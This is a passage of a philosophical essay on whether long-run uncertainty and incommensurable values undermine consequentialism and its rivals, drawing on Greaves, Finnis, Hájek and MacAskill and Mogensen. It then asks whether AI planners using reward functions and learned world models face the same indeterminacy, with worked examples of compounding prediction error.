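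A predictor could still help in one kind of case, where one option is better than the others in every respect. In notes added to the essay, Finnis allows that an option may "dominate" the others in this way, like the remedy that heals as well as relieving pain. The doctor might learn that one history dominated the other, although that seems unlikely over a thousand years.

The main problem Finnis raises disappears once people agree on a scale, as his example of road traffic shows. He thinks reason alone can't tell a community whether the convenience of driving faster than 10 miles an hour is worth the extra deaths, so a community that kept to 10 miles an hour and accepted the economic cost would not be making a mistake. But once a community has decided to allow faster driving, its courts have a definite standard for judging who drove negligently. An engineer who writes a reward for a machine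 makes a similar decision for the machine.

The table has "mostly" because Finnis would still object to what people do with such a scale. Economic analysts of law measure every outcome by what people would pay for it, and he rejects their method even though it gives answers. He also holds that nobody may intentionally kill an innocent person, whatever the scale shows. But these are objections to following the calculation, and he could no longer call its result senseless.

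### The option nobody took

Neither test helps with Hájek's problem, which is that there may be no facts for a predictor to report. Hájek starts from the objective consequentialist's definition of the right act as the one with the best consequences. Suppose a man helps an old lady across the road instead of going to the pub. He never went to the pub, so his going there has no consequences. Taken literally, the definition implies that whatever he did had the best consequences of any option, and also the worst. Consequentialists obviously mean the consequences that going to the pub *would have had*, but Hájek doubts that there are facts about these.

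Hájek first supposes that the world is chancy. If the man had gone to the pub and somebody there had tossed a coin, it might have landed heads and it might have landed tails. Hájek concludes that "it would have landed heads" and "it would have landed tails" are both false. Robert Stalnaker holds that such statements are indeterminate. On either view, neither statement is true. Every later conception is also a matter of chance, and the total value of the history in which the man went to the pub depends on the joys and sorrows of people who never existed.

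If the world is deterministic, an exact starting point fixes everything that follows, but "he went to the pub" is not exact. Perhaps arriving 17 milliseconds after a certain second would lead to a series of Buddhas and Einsteins, and arriving at 18 milliseconds to a series of Hitlers and Stalins. Hájek thinks there is no fact about exactly when the man would have arrived. This would not matter if every possible arrival led to a worse future than helping the old lady, but Hájek expects the futures to range from wonderful to horrific.

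A consequentialist could respond by evaluating only exact acts, such as arriving at 17 milliseconds. But nobody can choose to arrive at 17 milliseconds rather than 18, even if God has told them which is better. Hájek calls this problem clumsiness and considers it worse than cluelessness, because knowledge does not solve it.

Even an exact description of the man's arrival at the pub leaves the rest of the world unspecified. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves assumes determinism and says that a sufficiently precise description of an act settles the whole future. She could add that everything the act doesn't affect stays as it actually was. Hájek replies that in a deterministic world the man could have gone to the pub only if a law of nature, or the entire past back to the Big Bang, had been slightly different. There may be many equally slight differences that would have got him there, each leading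 to a different future.

Lenman had the same suspicion. He wonders, in a sentence that Hájek quotes, whether "there is nothing here for even God to know", but he does not pursue the idea. The logician Arthur Prior came closer in 1968. Prior says, in a passage that Boulter quotes, that an act has no total consequences, because the future also depends on what other free people choose.

Some philosophers believe there are basic facts about what would have happened, which nobody can discover. They can point out that a prediction such as "this coin will land heads" may be true now even though the toss is a matter of chance, so perhaps "it would have landed heads" can be true as well. Hájek answers that we can wait and see how a real coin lands, but nothing happens to settle a toss that never takes place. This shows how strange such facts would be, though it doesn't prove there are none. A moral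 theory that depended on an enormous number of them would be hard to accept.

Hájek also thinks objective consequentialism gives the wrong verdict in some cases where the missing facts are easy to identify. Suppose a psychopath considers connecting a doomsday device to a fair coin. Billions of people might die if he did so, but it isn't true that they would. Under a theory that evaluates acts only by what would happen, those possible deaths can't count against him.

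### Chances in place of facts

Hájek's remedy is to define the right act as the one with the highest expected value, calculated with objective chances at the time of choice. There is a definite chance that a coin lands heads given that the man goes to the pub, even if he never goes. Chances are much less sensitive to detail than outcomes are, so the man's clumsiness no longer matters. Arriving a millisecond later could change who becomes a dictator in the next century, but would hardly change the chance that somebody does.

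Hájek illustrates this with a Galton board, an upright board with rows of pegs. Nobody can predict how a single ball will bounce, but many balls dropped from the same point pile up at the bottom in a bell shape. If we move that point to the left, the whole pile moves to the left. He thinks the possible histories following a killing spree are similarly shifted towards the bad end, compared with those following a donation to Oxfam. We can know this without knowing any of the chances exactly.

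This repairs the definition, provided that there are chances for everything that matters, which Hájek assumes. It helps Greaves's donor much less. With the Galton board, we know which way we have moved the starting point. The donor doesn't know whether another bed net shifts the possible histories towards the good end or the bad end, which is exactly what the arguments about population dispute. There may be a fact about the chances, but she can't learn it from her evidence. Hájek grants that many cases are harder than choosing between giving to Oxfam and going on a killing spree. The chances wouldn't solve Finnis's problem either, since they don't supply the values.

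### Consequences that do not exist yet

Boulter raises a difficulty even about the act the agent does perform. He starts from claims consequentialists will find hard to deny. An act is right or wrong when the agent performs it, and according to consequentialism only its relation to its consequences makes it so. But a real relation can hold only between things that exist at the same time. Tim can't be taller than Tom if there is no Tom. When the doctor operates, most of the consequences that are supposed to make her act right do not yet exist.

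A consequentialist might say that the act becomes right later, as its consequences arrive. Boulter replies that a war could then be wrong now, right in a couple of years and wrong again after that, and that a finished act can't change. The consequentialist might instead say that the *expected* consequences make the act right. Boulter replies that these exist only as states of the agent's mind, and are no more actual consequences than a thought about a giraffe is a giraffe. He calls a theory that relies on them "quasi-consequentialism".

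The most direct answer is eternalism, the view that past, present and future are equally real, just as distant places are as real as this one. On this view, the patient's recovery exists at its own date, and the operation can stand in a relation to it. Boulter concedes that eternalism is very popular among metaphysicians, but he objects that it threatens to make the future fixed and deliberation pointless. That doesn't follow, because the doctor's decision in May can still cause the patient's recovery in June if both are real.

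It is less clear whether consequentialists can do without eternalism. The blog post *Consequences in time* (2012) argues that they can, in reply to a similar argument by Oreste Fiocco. Fiocco objects that future events would have to change the past by giving an act a property, such as rightness, that it lacked before. But if the only goal of a football match comes in the tenth minute, it turns out to be the winning goal because nobody scores afterwards, and the next eighty minutes don't change anything that happened in the tenth. Perhaps "this operation will turn out best" can likewise be true in May because of what happens later.

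If June is not yet real, it is hard to explain what makes that statement true in May. Jonathan Westphal tries to combine truths about the future with an unreal future. In *On what will be*, Heathwood (2007) argues that this proposal either is eternalism after all or relies on a peculiar principle about what makes statements true.

A consequentialist who doesn't want to take sides about time can use Hájek's chances, which exist when the agent chooses. Boulter rejects a similar proposal, that an act is right because of its power to produce good results, since he regards this power as an intrinsic property of the act. But the chance that an operation saves a man also depends on the blood bank and the nurses, so it isn't intrinsic to the operation. Boulter might still deny that the resulting theory is consequentialism, but that is mostly a dispute about the name and makes no difference to an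 agent who must choose.

### What a small improvement fails to settle

In both Greaves's cases and Finnis's, a small improvement to one option doesn't decide the choice, though neither writer makes the comparison. Greaves comes close when she contrasts cluelessness with the position of Buridan's ass. A little more hay in one bale would decide the choice for the ass, but an extra unit of near-term good doesn't decide it for the donor.

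Finnis mentions the everyday choice between going to a lecture, reading a good book, going to the cinema and talking to friends. If the cinema cuts its ticket price slightly, seeing the film becomes a better option than it was, but not necessarily a better one than talking to friends.

The improvement fails for different reasons in the two cases. The donor's evidence still allows probabilities on which giving is worse than keeping the money, so the donor needs better evidence. The discount makes the film cheaper without making it any more like friendship, and according to Finnis there is no rate at which to exchange the two. The person with a free evening therefore needs to decide what to pursue.

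Lenman's problem is different, because if the hidden effects of two acts are symmetrical, an agent who maximizes expected value will choose the act with the visible advantage, even if that advantage is small.

### Separate premises, and a case with both defects

Lenman and Greaves object that we lack evidence about long-run consequences, while Finnis objects that basic goods can't be measured against each other, so neither objection depends on the other's premises. Someone who thinks pleasure is the only good would reject Finnis's list of basic goods, but she still couldn't foresee which acts will lead to the most pleasure by the year 3000. Finnis's objection doesn't require trivial acts to change who is later born. Even in the last hour before Slater's comet, a woman who could either finish a great novel or talk to an old friend would face the kind of choice Finnis describes.

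In their strongest forms, the objections are incompatible. Lenman claims that the hidden consequences are far larger than the visible ones, which makes sense only if there is some measure on which they are larger. If Finnis is right that there is no such measure, Lenman's claim fails. Similarly, if Hájek is right, there are no facts about some of the history that Lenman says we can't know. A critic can still use all of these objections, but only as a series of fallbacks, arguing first that the consequences have no total value, and then that even if they had one, nobody could know it.

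Weaker versions of Greaves's and Finnis's objections can apply to the same choice. Suppose a city can afford to keep either a clinic or a library. The library will provide 20 units of knowledge. The clinic will provide 30 units of health if the long run goes well and 10 if it goes badly, and the evidence allows any probability $p$ from 0.4 to 0.6 that it goes well. One unit of health is worth $w$ units of knowledge, but nothing settles $w$ more exactly than somewhere between 0.5 and 3. The expected advantage of the clinic, in units of knowledge, is

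$$w(10 + 20p) - 20$$

| What the city has | Advantage of the clinic |
|---|---|
| Neither a prediction nor an agreed scale | −11 to +46 |
| Only an agreed scale, with $w = 1$ | −2 to +2 |
| Only a prediction that the long run goes well | −5 to +70 |
| Only a prediction that it goes badly | −15 to +10 |
| The agreed scale and the good prediction | +10 |
| The agreed scale and the bad prediction | −10 |

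The comparison is indeterminate unless the city has both a prediction and a common scale for health and knowledge. Finnis would reject even this description, because he denies that health and knowledge come in amounts that anyone could multiply by $w$. But a partial lack of a common scale is enough to make the comparison indeterminate.

Bed nets may be a real example, since donors can't foresee the long run and also disagree about how much an extra happy life is worth. If there is a correct answer that nobody has found, donors are ignorant about value as well as about the future, and further moral argument might help. If there is no correct answer, donors and everyone else will have to decide how much such a life counts, much as Finnis's community decides on a speed limit.

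## Do moral theories that do not maximize escape the problem?

Giving up maximizing for another moral theory answers these objections only if the other theory is less vulnerable to cluelessness about the long run, and Greaves doubts that any is. In her slides she claims that consequences are important on any plausible moral theory, so cluelessness is "just as bad" for the rivals of consequentialism. Lenman disagrees, because he thinks an agent should ordinarily give no moral weight to effects that even an ideally conscientious person couldn't foresee. He calls promoting good long-term results a "quite futile project" and thinks people should concern themselves with more local matters, such as treating each other with respect.

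Greaves is right about a large family of theories. Suppose a theory requires people to do good and to keep their promises. In the charity case, the expected value of giving could be anything from −190 to +210. If the donor has promised a friend that she will give, and breaking the promise is as bad as losing 50 units, the range becomes −140 to +260, and the comparison is still indeterminate. The promise would have to be worth more than 190 units to settle it. Requiring only good enough consequences doesn't help either, because the donor would still need to know whether the total is good enough.

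Lenman avoids this by leaving out the unforeseeable effects. But he needs a reason to leave them out, and one well-known argument implies that opponents of consequentialism will find it especially hard to give one.

### A drive to the supermarket

*The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, working paper 2019, published in *Philosophers' Imprint* 2021) argues that the long run is a bigger problem for non-consequentialists than for consequentialists. In its example, a drive to buy milk slightly delays other people, so it may well change who is later born, and the people who exist because of it will drive cars too. An average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in a thousand are fatal, so roughly one motorist in a hundred will be in a fatal accident. Over the centuries, the drive leads to some deaths and prevents others, and there is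 no reason to expect more of one than the other.

A consequentialist can let these effects cancel in expectation. Many non-consequentialists can't, because they think reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing it. They usually think reasons against harming are also stronger than reasons to benefit people. In a case from the philosopher Philippa Foot, a driver is hurrying to save five people from the tide, and the only quick route is a narrow path with someone on it. Most people think he must not run that person over. Since he would be actively saving the five, the difference between doing and allowing harm doesn't fully explain this verdict, and harming must also count for more than helping.

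MacAskill and Mogensen argue that actively helping people has no special priority over letting others help them. Such a priority would restore the balance, but they reject it with a case in which you can use the only vial of a drug to save one person or let somebody else use it to save five. Clearly you should let the five be saved.

To deal with uncertainty, they take a probability-weighted average of how strongly moral reasons favour each possible outcome. A simplified version shows why this leads to trouble. Suppose a drive has a visible benefit $b$ and also causes $n$ remote harms and $n$ remote benefits of one unit each. If a harm that the driver causes counts $k$ times as much as a benefit, the drive is worth

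$$b + n - kn = b - (k-1)n$$

If she stays at home, other people suffer and enjoy just as many harms and benefits, but she merely allows them. They count equally and cancel, so staying at home is worth 0. With a visible benefit of 1, the drive is worth:

| Weight of a harm the agent causes | 10 remote harms | 1,000 remote harms | 1 million remote harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $k = 1.01$ | 0.9 | −9 | −9,999 |
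| $k = 2$ | −9 | −999 | −999,999 |

Even an extra weight of one per cent on harms is enough to forbid the drive if it has many remote effects. Saving a child's life raises the same problem, because the rescuer is indirectly responsible for everything the child and her descendants do. MacAskill and Mogensen conclude that non-consequentialists should do as little as possible. Sealing oneself in a bomb shelter in Utah would prevent further effects, but travelling there and stocking it would have many effects of their own. They also mention devout Jains who have sat motionless until they starved to avoid harming any living thing. They consider the conclusion absurd enough to cast doubt on the premises.

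They compare the driver to someone who can win a dollar by rolling a pair of enchanted dice, which will either save a life or kill somebody. Rolling seems wrong, but nobody dies if the dice stay in their box, whereas just as many people die on the roads if the driver stays at home. In a closer comparison, a goddess would roll an identical pair if the person didn't roll. It is then much less obvious that the person must refuse the dollar.

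### Other people's choices and inscrutable chains

One reply is that an agent doesn't do harm if the harm comes about through somebody else's voluntary choice. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with an arms trader who could sell weapons to a murderous dictator. If he refuses, the dictator will buy them from a competitor. The trader should still refuse, and the natural explanation is that selling would make him an active party to the killing, even though the dictator gives the orders.

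An essay from an effective altruism forum, *deontology the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, replies that practical reasoning uses a narrower notion of causing than the paralysis argument does. We may blame an arms trader, for example, but not every supply chain that made a murder possible. The essay adds that your mother's marriage caused your birth, but her schoolteacher didn't.

This seems right as a description of how people assign blame, but other people's choices don't explain it. The trader and the driver differ in how much they can foresee. The trader knows what this buyer will do with these weapons, while the driver knows only that somebody, at some time, will crash. Also, many of the remote deaths result from a moment's inattention, which isn't a choice to harm anyone.

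The length and obscurity of the causal chain do not help either. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a stage magician's box containing millions of mechanisms that nobody understands. If you press the button on top, a person in the front row dies. You have plainly killed him, even though you don't know how the box works. But here too, you know who will die and that pressing the button will kill him.

Lenman may be right to draw the line at what we can foresee, but MacAskill and Mogensen object that no probability threshold could mark this line. Suppose you may ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold, and the probability that pressing a button would kill one person is just below it. You are about to press the button for some modest benefit when you learn that it would kill a million people instead, with the same small probability. You should obviously think again. The threshold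 must therefore depend on how much is at stake, but then we are weighing probabilities against harms, as MacAskill and Mogensen do in their argument.

This refutes a fixed threshold, but Lenman could instead say that we may ignore an effect if we have no evidence that it is more likely after one choice than after the other. Pressing the button makes a million deaths more likely, so we can't ignore them. Driving to the supermarket makes the driver a cause of more road deaths without making such deaths more likely overall. The main question is whether that alone is a reason to stay at home when nobody can say who will die or how. The arms trader example shows that it can matter who brings about a death that will happen anyway, but the trader knows far more about the deaths than the driver does.

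Another reply is that the drive is as likely to help any particular person as to harm them, so it makes nobody's prospects worse, and the driver gets her milk. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with a case from Frances Kamm, in which a town considers buying an ambulance whose computer disables the brakes if stopping for a pedestrian would lead to more deaths, among the patients on board, than driving on. Suppose this would save five patients a year and kill one pedestrian in a town of 10,000. If everyone is equally likely to be a patient or a pedestrian, each resident's annual risk of death falls by 4 in 10,000. MacAskill and Mogensen still think it would be wrong for the town to run such an ambulance. But towns run ordinary ambulances, which speed through traffic and occasionally kill somebody, and few people object. Kamm's ambulance seems wrong because it runs down a particular person in its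 way, and the drive for milk involves nothing like that.

Some philosophers hold that an act harms a person only if she would have been better off without it, so the drive can't harm people who exist only because of it. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that it can still harm others, and that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years before everyone it affected owed their existence to it. They are less sure that sitting still counts as merely allowing harm. If an earthquake throws you onto someone's chest and you stay there until she suffocates, for example, you have done more than let her die. They are therefore "not totally confident" that their argument supports immobility, but they expect that any alternative, such as a life without plans or intentions, would be nearly as unattractive.

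### Intended harm and foreseen harm

The driver doesn't intend any of the remote deaths. In *The Paralysis of Deontology* (2021), Chappell credits David O'Brien with suggesting that this is enough to escape paralysis. The suggestion relies on the doctrine of double effect, which restricts harm an agent intends more strictly than harm she merely foresees.

Grisez (1989), in *A Contemporary Natural-Law Ethics*, illustrates the distinction with somebody who reveals a shameful truth about another person. If he does it out of spite, the damage to that person's reputation is his end. If he hopes that shame will lead the person to repent, the damage is his means. If he is trying to protect an innocent third person, the damage is a side effect that he foresees and accepts. The driver in the supermarket case neither wants future crashes nor needs them to buy milk. If the special prohibition on harm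 covers only ends and means, she may make the trip.

Chappell thinks most non-consequentialists will want a wider prohibition. The death of the woman on the path is also a side effect, since it does nothing to help the five people on the beach. If only intention mattered, the driver would be allowed to run her over. Chappell suspects that killing her seems worse than causing the remote deaths mainly because she is visible. If so, it is hard to see why visibility should matter morally, and the prohibition on killing her may be no better founded than one on buying milk. He also mentions Howard Nye, who published a similar argument in 2014 and objects to relying on double effect by comparing small harms used as a means with much greater collateral harms.

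Double effect also faces Greaves's problem. Chappell notes that even a defender of double effect should accept that foreseen harms can make an act wrong if they outweigh its expected benefits. This doesn't rule out the drive, because the remote harms and benefits balance in expectation once harms lose their extra weight. But a donor who buys bed nets can't tell whether the long-run side effects outweigh the lives saved. Double effect saves her from paralysis, but she still faces the same uncertainty as a consequentialist donor.

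MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a different response. If an act aims to improve the very long-term future, for instance by preventing an engineered pandemic, its possible benefits may be as large as its hidden harms. This wouldn't permit ordinary errands, so they conclude that "your every motion must be at the service of posterity". They accept this and point out that consequentialism is just as demanding. But the response works only if people can tell which acts improve the long-term future. In his work from the same year on charities that provide bed nets or grant wishes, Mogensen doubted that donors can tell, and if he was right, this response fails too.

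### What Finnis lets people ignore

Finnis also prohibits some harms absolutely, but the paralysis argument doesn't apply to his view as it stands. The argument requires a total in which remote harms outweigh everything else, and he denies that there are such totals. In addition, his absolute prohibition covers only intended damage to basic goods. In section V.7 of his book, he says it is always reasonable to disregard some side effects, and often reasonable to disregard all of them.

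Yet Finnis also says that nobody should disregard foreseeable consequences. In his essay on legal reasoning, he condemns people who impose burdens on others that they wouldn't impose on themselves or their friends, only because they care less about the victims, even if those burdens are side effects. So some side effects count, and he needs a way to tell which. He mentions fairness, a person's prior commitments, and the law's standard of reasonable foresight.

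The legal standard doesn't help much. A court may ask whether a careful driver would have foreseen that a child might run into the road, but it won't ask about the child's great-grandchildren. Finnis himself thinks that social commitments and moral judgments set the limits of this standard, so someone who wants to know why she may ignore more distant consequences learns only that her society ignores them.

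Fairness gives a better answer. Finnis suggests that an agent ask whether she would still find the act reasonable if she were the one it harmed. Everybody alive today is at risk from accidents that would not have happened if somebody in 1700 had skipped an errand, and hardly anyone thinks that person should have stayed at home. By the same test, the driver may buy her milk. But suppose a firm buries toxic waste in drums that will leak in three hundred years. If its owners wouldn't accept such drums under their own houses, they are being unfair to the people who will be alive then. The test sets no date beyond which an agent can ignore the effects of her act, but her attention may stop where she has no idea how the act will affect anybody.

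To apply the test, an agent must know roughly how heavy the burden is. Finnis concedes that people can't use reason to compare all the benefits and burdens, and says they have to consult their own feelings about what would be too much to accept. That may work for a neighbour's noise, but it works less well for a laboratory experiment whose chance of starting a pandemic might be one in a hundred or one in a billion. Most people would refuse the first risk and accept the second, so they can't say whether the experiment is fair without knowing which it is. Greaves's problem therefore still arises for risks that people have identified but can't estimate.

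Commitments explain why people may ignore much of the good they fail to do. A scholar doesn't have to think about the patients he might have saved as a doctor whenever he studies. But commitments don't excuse harm in the same way. If a chemist was devoted to making better refrigerants, her devotion would not justify ignoring the ozone layer once somebody had described the danger. Finnis complains that consequentialists stop calculating wherever it suits what they already want, but his own view is open to a similar complaint, since a commitment also directs attention towards some effects and away from others. Finnis can reply that he openly treats the stopping point as a choice and requires that choice to be fair, but then the test of where someone may stop is fairness rather than commitment.

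### Whose decision is the speed limit?

Where fairness alone leaves a question open, a community can settle it by a decision, as Finnis's community did when it accepted the risks of driving faster than 10 miles an hour. Reason didn't dictate that decision. But now that it has been made, it is unreasonable for a man who drives at 60 and is struck by another car to claim that the other driver was negligent merely for exceeding 10, because he accepts the benefits of the decision and rejects its burdens.

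In a footnote, Finnis adds that reason still gives some guidance for the original decision. Bodily safety is always relevant, as are facts about reaction times and how easily people are injured. A driver who takes a second and a half to react covers about 40 metres at 60 miles an hour before braking, and about 7 metres at 10. A community should also treat traffic dangers consistently with other dangers.

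This is a reasonable way to deal with risks that people share. Most drivers are sometimes pedestrians, and a community can count the deaths each year and change the speed limit if there are too many. But people born in 2300 take no part in the decision and may get none of the benefits, and nobody can count the harm to them in time to reconsider. A community has to decide how much attention to give them, but it can't hold them to that decision as it holds the man who drives at 60.

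### A full account or a stopping rule

A theory requires a full account of the long run if its verdicts depend on a total that includes long-run effects. This applies to consequentialism, and also to theories that require good enough consequences or weigh promises against overall good. It applies to the doctrine of double effect too, if every side effect counts towards the balance of harm and benefit. A theory on which every remote death can count as the agent's doing requires even more, since applying it involves working out which harms she would cause and which she would merely allow. Greaves's claim holds for all of these theories. An absolute rule against torture requires no forecast, but it doesn't help a donor choose between charities.

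Lenman and Finnis need only a rule for which effects an agent may ignore, and a reason for ignoring them. The buried waste example shows that the cutoff can't be a fixed date, and the example of the button that might kill a million people shows that it can't be a fixed probability. Under a more promising rule, an agent would consider an effect only if the evidence connects it with one option more than another, and would then ask whether the people affected could fairly be expected to bear it. This rule would let the doctor operate without tracing her patient's descendants. The donor would have to think about population, because there are real arguments that bed nets affect it, but she wouldn't have to add up the results. If she found nobody whom the gift would treat unfairly, she could give, though she couldn't claim that giving was best in the long run. A consequentialist can't adopt the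 same rule merely because it is fair. She would have to show that following it has better consequences overall, counting the effects that the rule excludes.

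## Does an AI system that plans far ahead face the same indeterminacy?

Greaves's donor can study bed nets for years and still not know whether to fund them. A planning program would make the same choice in a fraction of a second, because its designers have already given it every number the calculation needs. Whether the objection still applies to the program depends on where those numbers came from and what the program is designed to maximize.

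### How a planner reaches a definite answer

Suppose a hospital robot carries blood samples to the laboratory at night. The short route uses a lift and runs past a ward, where the robot wakes one patient on average. This route takes two minutes if the lift is free and seven if it isn't. The long route always takes six minutes and wakes nobody.

The designers write a reward function, which assigns a number to whatever they want the robot to achieve or avoid. Theirs subtracts 1 for each minute and $w$ for each patient the robot wakes. The robot also needs a transition model, which gives the probability of each possible next situation after each action. If the model gives a probability of 0.8 that the lift is free, the expected value of the short route is

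$$-(0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 7) - w = -3 - w$$

The long route is worth −6, so the robot takes the short one if $w$ is below 3.

| Probability that the lift is free | Cost of waking a patient, $w$ | Short route | Long route | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | −5 | −6 | Short |
| 0.8 | 4 | −7 | −6 | Long |
| 0.5 | 2 | −6.5 | −6 | Long |

Whatever numbers the designers choose, one route comes out ahead or the two tie exactly. The comparison is never indeterminate.

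Research systems follow the same pattern with many more steps. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) defines the problem by a set of situations, a set of actions, a reward function, transition probabilities and a discount factor. The system has to learn the transition probabilities, so it records what happens after each action and trains neural networks to make those records as probable as possible. *Parallel Predictive World Models for Accurate and Efficient Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) describes a planner that works from images, including an image of the goal. It uses a world model, a learned program that predicts how a situation will change, to work out where each series of actions would lead. It then picks the series with the lowest "task cost", as defined by its designers.

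Card and Smith argue that reasonable people applying such a sum to morality can disagree about how valuable each outcome is, how probable it is, and how much weight the distant future deserves. The robot's designers have to settle all three before it can move. Card and Smith conclude that no way of valuing outcomes is universally acceptable, and that promoting one as correct is a political act.

This is close to Finnis's remark that adopting a system of weights and measures is nothing like calculating within one. Here the designers have adopted the weights, and the robot calculates with them. The hospital could ask its patients about broken sleep and then set $w$ to 2 or 4, but further calculation by the robot would not show which is right. If $w$ is 2, Finnis could agree that the short route has the higher score and still deny that anyone has discovered what a night's sleep is worth in minutes.

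The transition probabilities are less arbitrary, at least for the lift. If the hospital has records of ten thousand trips and the lift was free on eight thousand of them, 0.8 is a well-supported number. But software will also give a precise probability when there are no such records. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blogger asked an AI forecasting system from FutureSearch how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. After about five minutes, it gave an answer of 7 per cent. It sensibly cited the more than 200 viruses that cause colds and the failure of fifty years of work on vaccines. Its answer also included a warning that the United States doesn't routinely count colds, so it may be impossible to tell whether the rate has halved. Open Philanthropy describes this as a common problem with long-range forecasts, since a government may stop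 measuring something reliably before the date arrives.

A reader cannot tell from the forecaster's answer whether 6 or 12 per cent would have been just as reasonable. The same is true of other numbers the donor could have chosen instead of 0.50 for the long-run effect of bed nets, although she may remember how she arrived at hers.

### Small errors over many steps

If a model predicts each step correctly with probability 0.99, and its mistakes are independent, it predicts ten steps in a row correctly about 90 per cent of the time, 100 steps about 37 per cent, and 500 steps about 0.7 per cent.

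In practice, the mistakes are rarely independent. Many world models predict one step at a time and use each prediction as the starting point for the next. If the robot's model is wrong about where the robot will be in one second, it predicts the next second from the wrong place. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes these errors as accumulating multiplicatively. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists several methods that reduce the problem and concludes that none eliminates it.

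Janner and colleagues demonstrated the effect with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They recorded 450 steps of hopping and ran the same actions through their learned model 1,000 times. The predictions spread steadily further apart, and the regular rhythm of the hop faded. Predictions of 200 steps were fairly accurate, though shorter ones were more useful for training. Predictions of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from. A 2026 textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, still teaches that learned models are often accurate over short horizons and unreliable over long ones.

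They also proved a limit on how far a planner's real results can fall short of its predictions. Suppose that rewards lie between −1 and 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the model misplaces at most 1 per cent of the probability at each step. If the planner keeps to the behaviour that produced its training data, the real total is lower than the predicted one by at most

$$\frac{2 \times 0.99 \times 0.01}{(1 - 0.99)^2} = 198$$

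But the total can only lie between −100 and 100, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing. Janner and colleagues call this kind of analysis overly pessimistic, and their models did much better in practice. Still, a planner can't rely on a theorem to guarantee that small errors at each step will add up to only a small error overall.

How fast errors grow depends on what the world does with them. Suppose each step adds a new error of 1 centimetre and multiplies the existing error by $a$. After $n$ steps the error in centimetres is

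$$1 + a + a^2 + \cdots + a^{n-1}$$

| Multiplier $a$ | Error after 10 steps | Error after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 cm | 10 cm |
| 1 | 10 cm | 1 m |
| 1.1 | 16 cm | 1.4 km |

After ten steps it would be hard to tell which kind of world the planner is in, but after a hundred the difference would be enormous. Errors also grow at different rates in experiments. In *SmallWorlds* (2025), a benchmark for world models, the model MoSim had low errors at first, but they grew exponentially with the length of the prediction. The errors of three other models grew much more slowly. On one task, where an object spins and then comes to rest, errors even fell towards the end because a stationary object is easy to predict.

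A planner that reacts to what happens can also keep errors small, as a person balancing a broom does by correcting each wobble before it grows. *Why long model-based rollouts are no reason for bad Q-value estimates* (2024) compares "blind" plans, which fix every action beforehand, with plans that respond to each simulated situation. When plans respond, errors in long predictions need not grow exponentially. In a balancing task, some of the resulting controllers kept their balance for at least 5,000 steps in every one of 1,000 trials.

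A model that predicts the next step accurately can still plan badly over many steps. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reports tests of three versions of one world model, whose errors in predicting a single step differed by a factor of seven. When the goal was close, the versions with smaller errors planned better. When it was further away, the two most accurate versions planned worse than a program that acted at random, and the most accurate one planned worst of the three.

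A maximizer of expected value needs only the right probabilities, though, not a correct prediction of every outcome. On Hájek's Galton board, a model could predict the shape of the pile correctly even if it was wrong about where every ball would land. Errors do the most damage when they favour one option over another. *AR Forcing* (2026), which concerns robot navigation, warns that even a small drift in predictions can make a planner rank its options wrongly.

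Suppose a model rates plan A one unit of value above plan B. At each step, the model may be biased towards either plan by up to 0.02 units, and nobody knows which way. After $n$ steps, A's real advantage could be anything from $1 - 0.02n$ to $1 + 0.02n$. After 20 steps the range is 0.6 to 1.4, so A is better. After 100 steps the range is −1 to +3, and the evidence no longer favours either plan, but the planner would still calculate an advantage of exactly one unit. The planner therefore faces the problem Greaves describes, even though every step of its calculation used a single probability.

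The hospital robot avoids this because it checks its surroundings after each corridor and plans again from where it actually is. To correct her plans in the same way, a donor would have to see what her bed nets had done by the year 2500.

### Planning with many models

Engineers who don't trust any single model can give the planner a set of them, which is the engineering counterpart of an imprecise credence. Robust planning applies the worst-case rule that led the cautious donor to keep her money:

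$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\; \mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is a plan and $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of models.

Suppose the hospital's records are poor and the probability that the lift is free could be anything from 0.5 to 0.8. With $w$ at 2, the short route is worth between −6.5 and −5, and the long route is worth −6 for certain. A robust planner takes the long route. A planner that uses the midpoint, 0.65, values the short route at −5.75 and takes it. Both planners have the same evidence about lifts, but the first also follows a rule of caution. The evidence doesn't favor either that rule or the use of the midpoint.

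Many systems use a set of models without this caution. Janner and colleagues trained several networks on resampled versions of the same data and picked one at random for each predicted step, so that the results reflected the whole group. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) describes a planner that learns only from existing records. It uses 100 models because five are too few for long predictions. The group is meant to approximate a single probability distribution over ways the world might work, and the planner has no explicit rule of caution.

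Researchers can compare the approaches on a simulated robot by counting how often it falls. Nobody can run that test for the far future, so designers would have to choose a rule on other grounds. They would also have to decide how wide to make the set of models, and that decision alone can determine which option the rule picks, as the lower limit for $p$ did in the charity case. If some model in the set has every option ending in the same catastrophe, the worst cases are all equal and a rule that compares them can't choose between the options.

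Disagreement among the models is also a poor measure of how uncertain the planner should be, because models trained on the same records can make the same mistakes. A hundred models trained on what chemists knew about refrigerants in 1930 could all have failed to predict damage to the ozone layer.

### Predicting a child's next six years

An experiment with human research teams found this sort of agreement on a large scale. In 2017, the Fragile Families Challenge gave 160 teams data on 4,242 families with children born in large American cities around 2000 (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*). The data included 12,942 variables for each family, which interviewers had collected between the child's birth and age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen: the child's school grades and perseverance,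 whether the family had suffered material hardship or eviction, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training.

The organizers gave the teams the real outcomes for half of the families, to learn from, and tested the predictions on families whose outcomes they had held back. They measured accuracy by

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{sum of squared errors of the predictions}}{\text{sum of squared errors of always guessing the average}}$$

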